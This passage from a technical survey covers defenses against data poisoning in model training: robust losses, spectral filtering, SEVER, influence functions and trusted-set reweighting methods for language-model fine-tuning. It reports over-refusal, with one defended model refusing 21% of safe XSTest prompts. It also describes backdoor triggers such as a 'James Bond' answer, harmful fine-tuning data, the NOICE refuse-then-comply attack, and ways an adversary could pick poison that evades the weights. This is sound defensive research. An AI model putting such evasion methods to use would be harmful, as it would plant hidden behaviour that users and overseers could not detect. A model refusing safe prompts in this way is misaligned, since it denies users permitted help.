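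They also prove a positive result for estimating an average under strong contamination. Each learner uses a Huber loss that changes from quadratic to linear at a distance δ, and the filter removes equal numbers of values from both ends of the sample. This preserves the median, and every such learner's estimate lies within δ of the median of the filtered data. For bell-shaped data with standard deviation σ, the worst squared error is therefore at most of order

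(ε² + 1/n)σ² + δ²

where δ is the largest value among the learners. The guarantee covers ε below 2/7, or about 29%. The last term is the cost of serving a learner that resembles the mean, and more data does not reduce it.

In practice, sharing one filter among several models can raise their error rates only slightly. With 30% random label errors in CIFAR-10, Minchev and colleagues removed the 25% of examples with the highest loss and caught more than three quarters of the errors, which brought effective contamination below 10%. Using one filter for eight networks instead of tuning it for each raised their error rates by an average of 2.2% in relative terms, for example from 33% to 33.7%. The networks differed only in how strongly training penalized large parameters, so the increase would probably be larger for customers with very different models.

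For language models, the choice of scoring model matters more. The filter that Wan and colleagues used did no better than chance when they scored the data after six passes of fine-tuning instead of two. When they scored it with the model before fine-tuning, they had to discard 22.4% of the data to remove half the poison, more than three times as much as after two passes. A vendor therefore cannot assume that a threshold chosen for one scoring model suits another.

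### The tolerated fraction

Loss-based weights can tolerate contamination of up to one half when the adversary changes only outputs and its false values are extremely far from the clean ones, as the β-divergence theorem assumes. Trimming can tolerate at most the share of examples it discards, and its practical version has a proof only for corrupted outputs in simple models.

Under Huber's model or strong contamination, the adversary also chooses inputs. A single example can then break regression with a convex loss, or iterative trimming that starts from an ordinary least-squares fit, so both methods' breakdown points tend to zero as the dataset grows. Redescending losses can have higher breakdown points, but only if training reaches the right minimum.

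No theorem in this section gives a positive breakdown point for a language model. The largest tolerance in the experiments was to random preference flips, with Hölder-DPO still improving on DPO when 40% of preferences were flipped. If an adversary writes easily learned poison, trimming high-loss examples can be worse than no defense at any poisoning fraction, because discarding clean examples raises the poison's share.

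## Weights based on gradients and representations

Poisoned examples can each look ordinary and still do serious damage together. Dalalyan and Minasyan show this with points in p dimensions. The clean points follow a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and all the poisoned points sit at one spot, a distance of √p from the mean. Clean points lie at about the same distance, because small deviations in p directions add up to a length of about √p. Suppose an oracle identifies every point farther than 2√p from the true mean and the defender discards those. All of the poison survives, and the average of the remaining points has an error of about

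√(p/n) + ε√p

The best possible error is about √(p/n) + ε. With p = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the poison contributes 0.01 to this error, ignoring constants, but it can contribute 1 when points are filtered by distance. Such a filter can't separate the poison from the clean points, since all of them are about 100 from the mean.

### The direction of excess variance

The poison does stand out in the variance along one line. Clean points scatter in unrelated directions, so their variance along any line through the mean is about 1. The poisoned points, which are 1% of the data, all lie on one such line, and their squared distance of 10,000 from the mean raises the variance along it to about 100.

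In spectral filtering, the defender finds the line from the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. The matrix's top eigenvector is the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance in that direction is larger than clean data would produce, the defender lowers the weight of the points farthest out along it and checks again.

An adversary can respond by moving the poison closer to the mean, but then it does less harm. Poison with a share ε of the weight, at a distance s from the clean mean, shifts the average by εs and adds about εs² to the variance in that direction. Therefore

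shift ≈ √(ε × added variance)

With 1% poison, an added variance of 1 allows a shift in the mean of about 0.1, whatever the dimension. Limiting the variance therefore limits this shift, even if the defender never identifies the poisoned points. A defender who knows the clean covariance exactly can set a much lower limit on the added variance, reducing the error from about √ε to nearly ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction.

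### The iteratively reweighted mean

Dalalyan and Minasyan turn this idea into an estimator with three steps:

1. Start at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all n data points.
2. Choose weights that sum to 1, with none above 1/((1 − ε)n). Among these, pick the weights for which the covariance around the current estimate exceeds the clean covariance by as little as possible in its worst direction.
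3. Move the estimate to the weighted average and go back to step 2.

The cap in step 2 forces the weights to spread over at least (1 − ε)n points. Without it, the defender could make the variance tiny by putting all the weight on a few points near the current estimate. The cap also keeps effective contamination at or below ε/(1 − ε), which is 11.1% when 10% of the data is poisoned. Finding the weights is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it in reasonable time.

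Each round multiplies the distance from the true mean by at most

α = √(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε)

apart from a small error that more rounds cannot remove. A formula based on α sets the number of rounds in advance. For 10,000 dimensions it gives:

| Contamination fraction | α | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 8 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 19 |
| 27% | 0.97 | 209 |
| 28% | 1.02 | 0 |

The factor α reaches 1 when ε is (5 − √5)/10, or about 0.28. For smaller ε, each round shrinks the error bound, so the estimator keeps its near-optimal error rate and its rate breakdown point is at least 0.28. When ε is larger, the proof no longer guarantees that a round brings the estimate closer to the truth. The formula for the number of rounds then gives zero, and the procedure returns the initial geometric median.

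The whole procedure has a breakdown point of 0.5 because the geometric median it starts from does. But the median's error can grow like √p, and the procedure does no reweighting when the poisoned fraction is between 0.28 and 0.5. So 0.28 is a better measure than 0.5 of what the weights achieve. The weights may tolerate more poisoning than that, since 0.28 comes from an upper bound on the error, not from a successful attack.

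The basic version requires both ε and the clean covariance. Dalalyan and Minasyan show that a defender doesn't need to know ε if ε is below 0.28. If the covariance is also unknown and can have any shape, the error of their method rises to about √(p/n) + √ε, the best known rate for a practical algorithm. With 1% poison, the second term is 0.1 instead of 0.01. A defender who filters gradients is in this position because nobody knows the covariance of clean gradients in advance.

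### Robust gradient descent

Ordinary training moves the model along the average of the examples' gradients, so a defender can replace that average with a robust estimate. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, do this at every step. Their estimator discards gross outliers, then splits the dimensions into the half where the gradients vary most and the half where they vary least. It takes a plain average in the low-variance half, where poison can have little effect, and repeats the procedure on the high-variance half until one dimension is left.

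With enough data, the error in the fitted parameters is of order √(ε log p), which barely grows with the dimension p. In simulated linear regressions with 10% poison, the error stayed near 0.1 as the dimension rose, while the errors of least squares, a Huber loss and iterative trimming grew. The simulated adversary corrupted both inputs and outputs, which defeats trimming by loss.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at no less than some minimum rate in every direction. The gradients need bounded fourth moments, which rules out very heavy tails, and each step uses a fresh batch of examples. For linear regression, the contamination fraction must also satisfy

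ε < C τ_ℓ² / (τ_u² log p)

even with unlimited data. Here τ_u and τ_ℓ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss, and C is an unspecified constant. If the largest curvature is ten times the smallest and p is 10,000, the limit is about 0.1% times C.

Curvature matters because the gradients in linear regression vary more when the model is far from the solution. The error in the estimated gradient can then be larger than the gradient itself, and training makes no progress. Prasad and colleagues saw this in simulations, where the model stayed at its starting point once ε was high enough. Logistic regression has gradients that do not grow in this way, and its limit is a constant that does not depend on the dimension.

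### SEVER

Estimating a robust mean at every step is expensive, and most of those estimates would remove nothing. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, therefore filter only after training has nearly converged. Their algorithm, SEVER, trains a model on all the data by any standard method and computes each example's gradient at the resulting parameters. It subtracts the average gradient and finds the direction v in which the remainders vary most. Each example then gets the score

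τ_i = ((∇ℓ_i(θ) − average gradient) · v)²

SEVER removes examples with high scores, retrains on the rest and repeats until the total score is low enough. The version in the theorem picks a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, so it removes each example with a probability proportional to its score. If poison accounts for most of the variance along v, each round removes more poison than clean data on average. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues instead removed a fixed share of examples in each round, starting with the highest scores.

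The guarantee covers strong contamination, under two conditions. The clean gradients must have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, at every setting of the parameters that training could reach. The average clean gradient in the sample must also be within σ√ε of its true value. SEVER then returns, with a probability of at least 90%, a model at which the true average gradient has a length of at most

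γ + O(σ√ε)

where γ measures how far training was from converging. The dimension d does not appear in this bound. By contrast, Diakonikolas and colleagues note that naive outlier removal tolerates only a fraction of order 1/√d, which is 1% for 10,000 parameters and about 0.001% for seven billion.

A small gradient means only that the model is near a stationary point of the clean loss. If that loss is convex, the model's loss is also within a multiple of (σ√ε + γ)r of the minimum, where r is the radius of the allowed parameter region. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) gives a related result that holds regardless of the algorithm. A model that minimizes loss on the contaminated data also does well on the clean data if the gradients have bounded covariance at every parameter setting under both distributions. In principle, a defender therefore only needs to find a reweighted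 dataset whose gradients do not vary too much in any direction.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on a spam filter, a linear classifier trained on 4,137 emails with 5,116 features. Without poison, its test error was 3%. They ran 96 variants of a poisoning attack designed to evade outlier detection. With 1% poison, SEVER's worst error rate was 7.3%, while the worst rates for the other defenses ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. Those defenses included filters based on loss, on the length of each gradient, and on its distance from the average gradient, so knowing the direction substantially lowered the worst error rate.

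At 3% poison, SEVER's worst error rate rose to 13.5%. Some of the poisoned emails had labels that matched the model's current predictions and gradients of exactly zero, so their scores were unremarkable. Once SEVER had removed the other poison, the retrained model misclassified these emails, and their scores became large. Two rounds of filtering were too few for six of the attacks, but with a third round the error rate was at most 7.4% on all six.

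A loss filter did especially badly on simulated data. Against the attacks that hurt it most, its error rate exceeded 30% with only 1.5% poison, compared with 5.8% on clean data. SEVER's error rate never exceeded 9.05%, even against the attacks that hurt SEVER most.

### A provable case for preference data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's preferences, then trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to earn a high reward. In the offline version, both steps use a fixed dataset. Mandal and colleagues prove guarantees for offline RLHF when an attacker has altered a fraction ε of the preference pairs, including the labels and the features that describe each response.

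Their simplest method combines spectral filtering with trimming by loss. It rescales the feature differences between the two responses in each pair so that clean differences vary about equally in every direction, then removes pairs that cause excess variance. It then fits the reward model to the 1 − ε fraction of the remaining pairs that the model explains best. Trimming alone would handle flipped labels, but not the extreme inputs that an attacker could create by changing the features.

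The guarantees limit how much reward the resulting policy loses compared with a target policy. They depend on how well the clean data cover the relevant features. In the table below, d is the number of features and H is the number of steps in a response.

| What the clean data must cover | Lost reward grows with | Preference pairs needed, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | Almost ε | A polynomial in d, divided by ε² |
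| Directions in which the target policy's features vary | ε^(1/4) for small ε | H^1.5 d⁵/ε³ |
| The target policy's average features | √ε | H²d⁴/ε² |

With 10 features, one step and 10% contamination, the second case requires about 100 million pairs and the third about a million. The third bound on lost reward is also proportional to H²d^1.5, while the total reward is at most H√d. Setting the other constants to 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(Hd)². This threshold is 1% for one step and 10 features. If each token counts as a step, it falls to one in a million for 100-token responses, still with 10 features.

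These results show that robust learning from preferences is possible in principle when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Mandal and colleagues give only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave fine-tuning language models to future work.

### Tracing harm back to training examples

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Raising the weight of example z lowers the loss on a test query q roughly in proportion to

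∇ℓ_q(θ) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z(θ)

where H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. SEVER looks for a direction in the training gradients themselves, whereas an influence function measures each gradient against a query that the defender chooses.

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) uses influence scores to look for poisoned examples. The method computes each example's average influence on a set of queries, then recomputes it after adding words meant to reverse the text's meaning. The influence of a normal example should change sign. If a poisoned example works through its trigger, its influence should stay the same, so the method flags examples with a strong influence whose sign does not change.

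Li first tested the method on T5-small, a small language model, with 50,000 training examples. Of these, 1,000 contained a trigger, the name James Bond, and were falsely labeled positive. The method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned, for a precision of 3.5%. Picking examples at random would have given 2%. Removing the flagged examples reduces effective contamination from 2% to 1.98%.

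Li nevertheless reports that retraining without the flagged examples brought the model's answers back to about the level of a model trained on clean data. A few very influential examples could explain this, but so could ordinary variation between training runs, because the attack had only raised the share of positive answers from 62.1% to 64.4% over 32 test tasks.

The second test gives better evidence. Li fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after changing 1% of the training examples to contain the trigger and the answer "James Bond always wins." Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. After Li removed those 100 and retrained, the model no longer gave the planted answer, and its math accuracy did not change. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so roughly 60 of the 75 poisoned examples must have remained,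 and removing the most influential fifth was apparently enough to stop this attack.

Li says the method needs no prior knowledge of the attack. But the queries in the first test were the 100 test inputs with the highest density of trigger words, which a defender could choose only after noticing the harm, so the method seems more useful for investigating a known failure than for screening a new dataset. Loss-based filtering also did poorly in this test. None of the 1,000 highest-loss examples was poisoned, although a random selection would have included about 20.

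### Gradients of a language model

Sample size is the most obvious obstacle to applying these theorems to fine-tuning. SEVER's conditions hold with high probability once the number of examples reaches about d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and setting σ to 1. For a model with seven billion parameters and a fine-tuning set that is 10% poison, d/ε is 70 billion examples.

The requirement could be much lower if gradients vary in only a few directions. Dalalyan and Minasyan's bounds depend on the effective rank (the total variance divided by the variance in the direction where it is largest) rather than the number of coordinates. Several papers report low-rank structure in fine-tuning. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) cites evidence that a few directions dominate the gradients, and *AGZO* (2026) finds that the singular values of each layer's gradient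 fall off quickly. *DiaBlo* (2025) measures low ranks for the activations and output gradients of an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on GSM8K.

Spectral filtering depends on how gradients differ from one example to another, but most of this evidence concerns the rank of one layer's gradient matrix or of the factors that produce it. A thousand examples could each have a rank-one gradient, and those gradients could still point in unrelated directions.

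*Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) compares gradients across examples, using one gradient per text sequence. How concentrated the gradients are depends on the weight matrix, so a defender's choice of layer could change which examples look unusual. Its results come from pretraining, and the pattern may differ in fine-tuning.

Concentration of clean examples' gradients in a few directions can hurt a defense as well as help it. Suppose the gradients have a total variance of 100. If the variance is spread evenly over 10,000 directions, σ is 0.1 in each direction, and 1% poison can cause an error σ√ε of about 0.01. If half the variance lies in one direction, σ is 7.1 in that direction and the error can be about 0.7, because the adversary can use a direction in which large gradients are normal. The sampling error from 1,000 examples is about 0.3 in both cases.

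Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often have a few large singular values and many small ones, and they suggest designing a version of SEVER for such data. A defender who used the current version with a strict limit on the variance would remove clean examples, possibly the only ones on a rare subject.

The guarantee requires bounded variance at every parameter setting, which is also doubtful because some text produces extremely large gradients. Clipping the gradients would limit σ, but the guarantee would then apply to the clipped gradients, whose average can be zero at a model that does not minimize the original loss.

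A more basic problem is that SEVER's guarantee for non-convex losses does not rule out the model the adversary wants. When the clean examples cover only a sentiment task, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, a model that classifies sentiment perfectly and also answers harmful requests can be a stationary point of the clean loss, where the average clean gradient is zero. So can a backdoored model if the trigger never appears in the clean data.

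SEVER could still remove such poison in practice, since harmful answers may well share a gradient direction. However, it filters after the model is trained, and a language model that fits nearly every example has small gradients on the poison too, as with the spam emails that had zero gradients. Filtering earlier in training would avoid this, but the theorem covers only models near a stationary point.

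Representations are more useful than gradients once the model has fit the training data. For the last layer of a language model, the gradient at each token is the product of the representation and the prediction error. When the model fits the token, the error and the gradient vanish, but the representation does not, so a defender can run the same spectral filter on representations at any time. But representations mainly reflect a text's content, so the filter may separate harmless subjects from each other more clearly than it separates poison from clean data.

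### Low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers requires about 4.2 million trainable parameters.

Spectral filtering needs much less storage when only the adapters are trained. At four bytes per number, the gradients of 1,000 examples take up about 28 terabytes for a full model with seven billion parameters, but about 17 gigabytes for the adapters. However, 1,000 examples are still far too few for SEVER's theorem, which would require about 42 million with 10% poison. The loss also remains nonconvex, because the model's output depends on the product of the adapter matrices B and A.

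Adapters also change the effect of poison when there is no filter. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in theory and in experiments. LoRA was more robust to backdoors but more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which aims to lower overall accuracy. They attribute this to LoRA restricting the model to simpler changes, which makes a special response to a trigger harder to learn but also leaves the model less able to fit the clean task around corrupted examples. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theory, which assumes networks of infinite width in which only one layer differs between the two methods. A provider worried mainly about backdoors has some reason to prefer adapters, but using them does not guarantee the conditions under which the filtering theorems hold.

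## Weights learned from a small trusted set

When poison is easy to fit and its gradients look ordinary, a defender cannot detect it from the suspect data alone. A trusted set gives the defender examples the adversary did not write. *SEAL* uses these examples to rank the suspect ones before fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' Bayesian Data Scheduler uses them to train the model and adjust the example weights at the same time. Nguyen and colleagues' Antibody uses them to prepare the model before fine-tuning, then computes example weights from the model's tendency to refuse.

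### Ranking examples with SEAL

*SEAL* has four steps:

1. Start from a model that already refuses harmful requests.
2. Use the trusted set to learn a weight for every suspect example.
3. Rank the examples by weight and keep a chosen share, such as the top 80%.
4. Fine-tune the safe model on the examples that remain, all with equal weight.

The second step is the bilevel problem introduced earlier. Let σ_i(ω) be the weight of suspect example i, where ω is a list of adjustable numbers, one per example. With M trusted examples, the problem is:

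minimize (1/M) Σ ℓ(θ*(ω); trusted example), where θ*(ω) minimizes Σ σ_i(ω) ℓ_i(θ)

An exact solution would require retraining the model for every candidate ω. The method instead trains two models side by side. Model A learns from the trusted set and the weighted suspect set, while model B learns only from the weighted suspect set. For each suspect example it draws, the method updates

ω ← ω − α (loss under A − loss under B) ∇σ_i(ω)

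where α is a step size. If A fits an example worse than B does, the example probably conflicts with the trusted data, and its weight falls. For instance, a harmful answer might have a loss of 3 under A and 0.5 under B. A difficult but harmless math problem might have a loss of 3 under both, so its weight would not change.

Two language models take up a lot of memory, so the experiments mostly use a version that drops model B. This version assumes that model B's loss is zero, because a model with far more parameters than examples can fit them all. The math problem and the harmful answer then both have a gap of 3. This is close to ordinary loss-based weighting, except that the loss comes from a model that also trains on trusted data.

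In the main test, about 22,000 of 112,000 fine-tuning examples were potentially unsafe, and the method kept the top 80%. The cutoff therefore matched the share of poisoned data, which a defender would not normally know. GPT-4 rated the resulting Llama-3 model's answers to harmful prompts better than those of a model fine-tuned on all the data 69% of the time. For a model fine-tuned on a random 80% of the data, the rate was 56%. These win rates do not measure how many unsafe answers remain.

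A fixed cutoff limits how much poison the method can tolerate. If the defender keeps a share q of the data and ε is larger than 1 − q, even a perfect ranking leaves an effective contamination of

(ε + q − 1) / q

When q is 80%, even a perfect ranking leaves 12.5% poison in a file that started with 30%, and 37.5% in a file that started with 50%. Keeping less data allows more poison to be removed, but the ranking may then contribute little. When *SEAL* kept only 20% of the data, the safety win rate of another model, Merlinite-7B, rose by about 14 points over full fine-tuning. A random 20% raised it by 15 points. Random selection does not change the poison's share, so that gain presumably came from training on fewer examples for less time. The ranking did help when 80% was kept, raising the win rate by 16 to 19 points, compared with 5 for random selection.

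The trusted set in these tests held 112,000 general instruction examples, so it was not small. The examples came from the same collection as the clean data. This overlap resembles semi-verified learning, in which trusted and clean examples share a distribution. The selector may therefore have learned partly to recognize that collection.

### Learning the weights and the model together

Hu and colleagues treat the weights and the model's parameters as unknowns to infer together. Every suspect example starts with the same weight, and the Scheduler then repeats three steps:

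1. Draw a batch of trusted examples and a batch of suspect ones.
2. Update the model to lower its loss on the trusted batch plus its weighted loss on the suspect batch.
3. Adjust the suspect examples' weights according to their losses under the updated model.

The updates also include random noise, so the final weights and parameters are a sample from a probability distribution over plausible combinations. A theorem guarantees that this sampling converges under certain conditions, but it does not bound the harmful score. The model at the end of the run is used as is, so the method needs no cutoff and no second round of training.

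Each example has an adjustable number w_i, which a function turns into its weight σ_i. Without the noise, the prior and constant factors, the weight update is

w_i ← w_i − η ∂/∂w_i Σ_k σ_k ℓ_k(θ)

Like the cheaper version of *SEAL*, this assumes that a model trained only on the suspect set would fit it almost perfectly. The effect of the update depends on the function:

| Function | Weight σ_i | Change in w_i, times the step size |
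|---|---|---|
| Identity | w_i | −ℓ_i |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(−w_i)) | −σ_i(1 − σ_i)ℓ_i |
| Softmax | exp(w_i) / Σ_k exp(w_k) | −σ_i(ℓ_i − weighted average loss) |

Because losses are positive, the easiest way to reduce their weighted sum is to shrink every weight. The identity and sigmoid functions allow this, so they lower the weights of benign examples too. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so one can fall only if others rise, and which ones rise depends on the weighted average loss.

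Suppose three benign examples each have a loss of 0.5 and a harmful one has a loss of 4.5. With equal softmax weights, the average loss is 1.5. Per unit of step size, the update raises w_i by 0.25 for each benign example and lowers it by 0.75 for the harmful one. With the identity function instead of softmax, it would lower w_i by 0.5 for each benign example and by 4.5 for the harmful one. Training on the trusted refusals makes this separation possible by keeping the loss on harmful answers high.

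With 10% poison, softmax gave a harmful score of 1.2 and a task accuracy of 93.7%. The identity function gave 16.5 and 0%, which fits the explanation that it discards the benign data too. Sigmoid fits that explanation less well, because its accuracy of 92.2% means it can't have suppressed the benign examples very much. Its harmful score was 16.7, possibly because it lowered the harmful weights too slowly.

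### Harmful scores from 0% to 100% poison

The main experiment used Llama2-7B and 1,000 suspect examples. It also used 1,000 trusted examples, except at 100% poison. The benign suspect data came from the sentiment task, and the harmful data came from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers labeled for safety.

Hu and colleagues compared the Scheduler with four other defenses. Three prepare the model before fine-tuning on the customer's file. Vaccine makes the model's refusals withstand shifts in its internal representations, and RepNoise pushes the model's representations of harmful text toward random noise. Booster simulates a step of harmful training and adjusts the model so that such a step reduces its loss on harmful data by less. The fourth, Lisa, alternates between trusted and suspect data during fine-tuning and limits how far the model moves in each phase.

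| Poison in the file | Plain fine-tuning | RepNoise | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 14.5 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 39.1 | 25.5 | 1.3 |
| 30% | – | – | – | – | 40.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | – | – | – | – | 77.2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | – | – | – | – | 75.9 | 1.5 |
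| 100% | – | – | – | – | 76.6 | 1.8 |

The Scheduler's harmful score stayed between 1.2 and 1.8 as poison rose from 30% to 100%, while Booster's was above 75 at 50% poison and higher. With 10% poison and only 100 trusted examples, the Scheduler scored 1.7 and Booster 62.2. The Scheduler's accuracy on the sentiment task was 92.9% even at 90% poison, when the file contained only 100 benign examples. Sentiment is evidently an easy task to learn, and accuracy on a harder task might fall more.

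Booster also weakened as the file grew, even though the poison stayed at 10%. Its harmful score rose from 3.8 with 500 examples to 33.6 with 2,000 and 73.4 with 10,000. A larger file means more harmful examples and more training steps, and Booster's preparation cannot adapt to either. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) found a similar weakness in models with public weights, where continued harmful training made the model less safe in all 72 runs with such defenses.

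### Why the Scheduler did not break at 100%

The one-half argument assumes that the defender has no prior idea of the answer, and for harmful requests the trusted refusals supply one.

The trusted refusals also usually outnumbered the harmful answers. At 90% poison, the Scheduler trained on 900 harmful answers and 1,000 trusted refusals, so poison made up 45% of the combined data. At 100%, Hu and colleagues used 5,000 trusted examples to make the defense more stable, which reduced poison to a sixth of the total.

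A less prominent experiment is a harder test. It used a file of 10,000 examples with 30% poison, which contains 3,000 harmful answers. If the trusted set had its default 1,000 refusals, harmful answers outnumbered trusted refusals three to one. The Scheduler's harmful score was still only 1.3, against 77.2 for Booster.

Reweighting can't explain the low harmful score when 100% of the suspect set is harmful. The softmax weights still sum to 1, so the method can only move weight from one harmful example to another. For example, if four harmful examples have losses of 4, 4, 4 and 5, the first three gain weight because their losses are below the average of 4.25. The low score must therefore come mainly from training on the trusted refusals.

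The finished model would also be useless for the customer's task, because a fully poisoned file contains no task data and the original Llama2-7B scores 0% on the sentiment test without fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues report no accuracy for this case. Under the working definition, a model that can't do the task is a utility breakdown even if it is safe.

Two ablations at 30% poison help separate the effect of the weights from that of direct training on the trusted set. Mixing the trusted and suspect sets without weights gave a harmful score of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for the full method. Using the weights without the trusted set gave 78.1. The Scheduler has no earlier alignment stage, so removing the trusted set also removed its training in refusal. Direct training on trusted examples therefore accounted for most of the reduction in harmful score, and the weights cut the remaining score by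 about nine tenths. Neither ablation covers 100% poison.

Other ablations are harder to reconcile with this account. Sigmoid weights gave a harmful score of 16.7 at 10% poison, which is worse than the score without weights at 30% poison. The main method lets the weights vary freely. In one test, adding a bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 10 raised the harmful score from 1.2 to 20.1, although a prior that wide should barely constrain the weights. The benefit of weighting may depend on training details that the update rule does not capture.

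### New weights for every batch

Nguyen and colleagues use their trusted refusals before the customer's file arrives. Their method, Antibody, also requires the provider to have a collection of harmful answers, which the Scheduler does not require. During this preparation, Antibody trains the model to refuse while keeping it in a region where the loss on harmful answers is nearly flat, so the gradients from those answers start small. It also simulates a harmful training step and trains the model to keep refusing after that step.

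The weights during fine-tuning come from the comparison with a stock refusal, which the method picks at random from a list of 100:

r_i = log p(completion | prompt) − log p(refusal | prompt)

weight_i = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ)

The sum covers the batch, and τ is the temperature. The weights change with the model, so benign examples gain weight as the model learns the task. But if harmful examples weaken the model's refusals, their weights also rise and the damage can accelerate. The simulated harmful step is meant to prevent this.

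In the default test, the fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples, 20% of them poisoned and the rest math problems. Plain fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 23.9. Preparing the model in a flat region reduced the score to 13.0. Adding the weights cut that by about two thirds, to 4.4, but also lowered math accuracy from 16.0% to 13.8%. Adding the simulated step reduced the harmful score to 1.2 and raised accuracy to 15.1%.

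At 25% poison, the highest level in this comparison, Antibody's harmful score was 1.3, compared with 8.2 for Lisa and 13.5 for Booster. Vaccine scored 29.3, slightly worse than plain fine-tuning at 27.9. Weighting within batches would be less effective at much higher poison levels, because if every example in a batch is harmful, the weights still sum to 1 and the model takes a full training step on harmful data. With batches of 16, this would almost never happen at 25% poison but would happen in about 19% of batches at 90%. The Scheduler's softmax covers the whole file, so a batch of harmful examples can have a small total weight as long as the file contains benign ones.

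Antibody did worse in a single run on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with a harmful score of 24.2, compared with 11.4 for Lisa and 39.5 for plain fine-tuning. That run made 100 passes through the data instead of 20, but the extra passes are probably not the main cause, since Antibody's score stayed below 10 on math problems even after 100 passes. It is more likely that answers to general instructions resemble answers to harmful questions more closely than math solutions do.

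Nguyen and colleagues also warn that commonly used BeaverTails splits overlap, so some material appears in more than one of the trusted, poisoned and test sets. They built separate splits for their own experiments. Hu and colleagues largely follow the earlier setup, so overlap could have made their harmful examples easier to recognize.

### Which refusals the trusted set contains

A trusted set can contain only correct examples and still offer little protection. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, tested this with a defense that corrects the model instead of weighting examples. After each step on the suspect data, it measures the loss on a trusted batch. If the loss L exceeds a limit τ, the method moves the parameters by

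−((L − τ) / ‖g‖²) g

where g is the gradient of the trusted loss. This is the shortest move that would bring the loss back to the limit if the loss were linear, and the method caps its size for stability. Trusted examples play a similar part in the Scheduler, where they keep the loss on harmful answers high, so the choice of examples probably matters there too.

The researchers added harmful examples equal to 10% of a set of math problems, and varied how similar the trusted examples were to the file. The harmful score was 68.8 with the least similar trusted examples and fell to 11.4 with more similar ones. It rose to 16.6 with the most similar, which covered too narrow a range of harmful behavior.

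The score, averaged over four sources of harmful data, was 58.8 with dissimilar trusted examples, 16.5 with the most similar ones, 15.9 with a random selection, and 9.5 with a selection that balanced similarity and variety. A provider that cannot predict the attack would therefore do reasonably well with a broad random sample.

Chen and colleagues score each trusted example by its similarity to the nearest example in the fine-tuning file, which may be poisoned. The highest-scoring refusals may therefore be those that answer nearly the same questions as the poisoned examples. This helps against an attacker who ignores the defense, but one who plans for it could add harmless-looking examples that shift the selection of trusted examples toward other subjects.

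The trusted set in these experiments was 3% as large as the fine-tuning set. When the researchers mixed it into the training data without the correction step, the average harmful score was between 74 and 83 for all three selection methods they tried. The unweighted mixture in the Scheduler's ablation did far better, probably in part because it had as many trusted examples as suspect ones.

### Poison that could get through

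Hu and colleagues took their harmful data from a public dataset and did not optimize it against the defense, but they did try other attacks. With BeaverTails refusals as the trusted set, the Scheduler scored between 0.8 and 1.9 against harmful data from two other collections. It scored between 1.5 and 1.7 when every fine-tuning example began with a prompt that gave the model a new identity, even at 80% poison. The refusals evidently protect against a fairly wide range of openly harmful answers.

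They also count the run with no harmful data as a test against benign examples that weaken refusals. But plain fine-tuning scored only 1.3 in that run, so there was almost no damage to prevent. Outlier benign examples like those described earlier would be a better test.

The adversary in these attacks never chose poisoned examples based on the weights they would receive. BeaverTails is public, so an adversary could assemble a similar trusted set, run the Scheduler on its own computer and submit only the harmful examples that end up with high weights. The experiments don't show how much damage those examples would do.

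Some poisoned examples target behavior that the trusted set does not cover, such as the disputed refund period or the James Bond backdoor. In the exact bilevel problem, the defender has no reason to lower the weights of these examples, because they need not raise the loss on the trusted set. The loss-based rule, which takes less compute, might lower their weights if the examples were hard to fit, but it would raise them if the model learned the trigger quickly, as image classifiers often do.

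Other poison agrees with the trusted set. One example is refusals of harmless questions, which make the model less useful rather than less safe. A model trained on 1,000 refusals would predict these examples easily, so their losses would tend to be below average and the Scheduler would give them more weight. Even without this attack, a model trained with the Scheduler fully refused 21% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal. Accuracy on the sentiment task does not measure this problem.

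Poisoned examples can also make a model less safe by imitating refusals. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack called NOICE, which trains a model to refuse a harmless request on safety grounds and then answer it anyway. The model later does the same with harmful requests. The poisoned examples contain no harmful content and open in the same way as trusted refusals, so a model trained on the trusted refusals may have a low loss on the poisoned examples, and the Scheduler may give them a high weight.

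## Whether weights matter once the model fits every example

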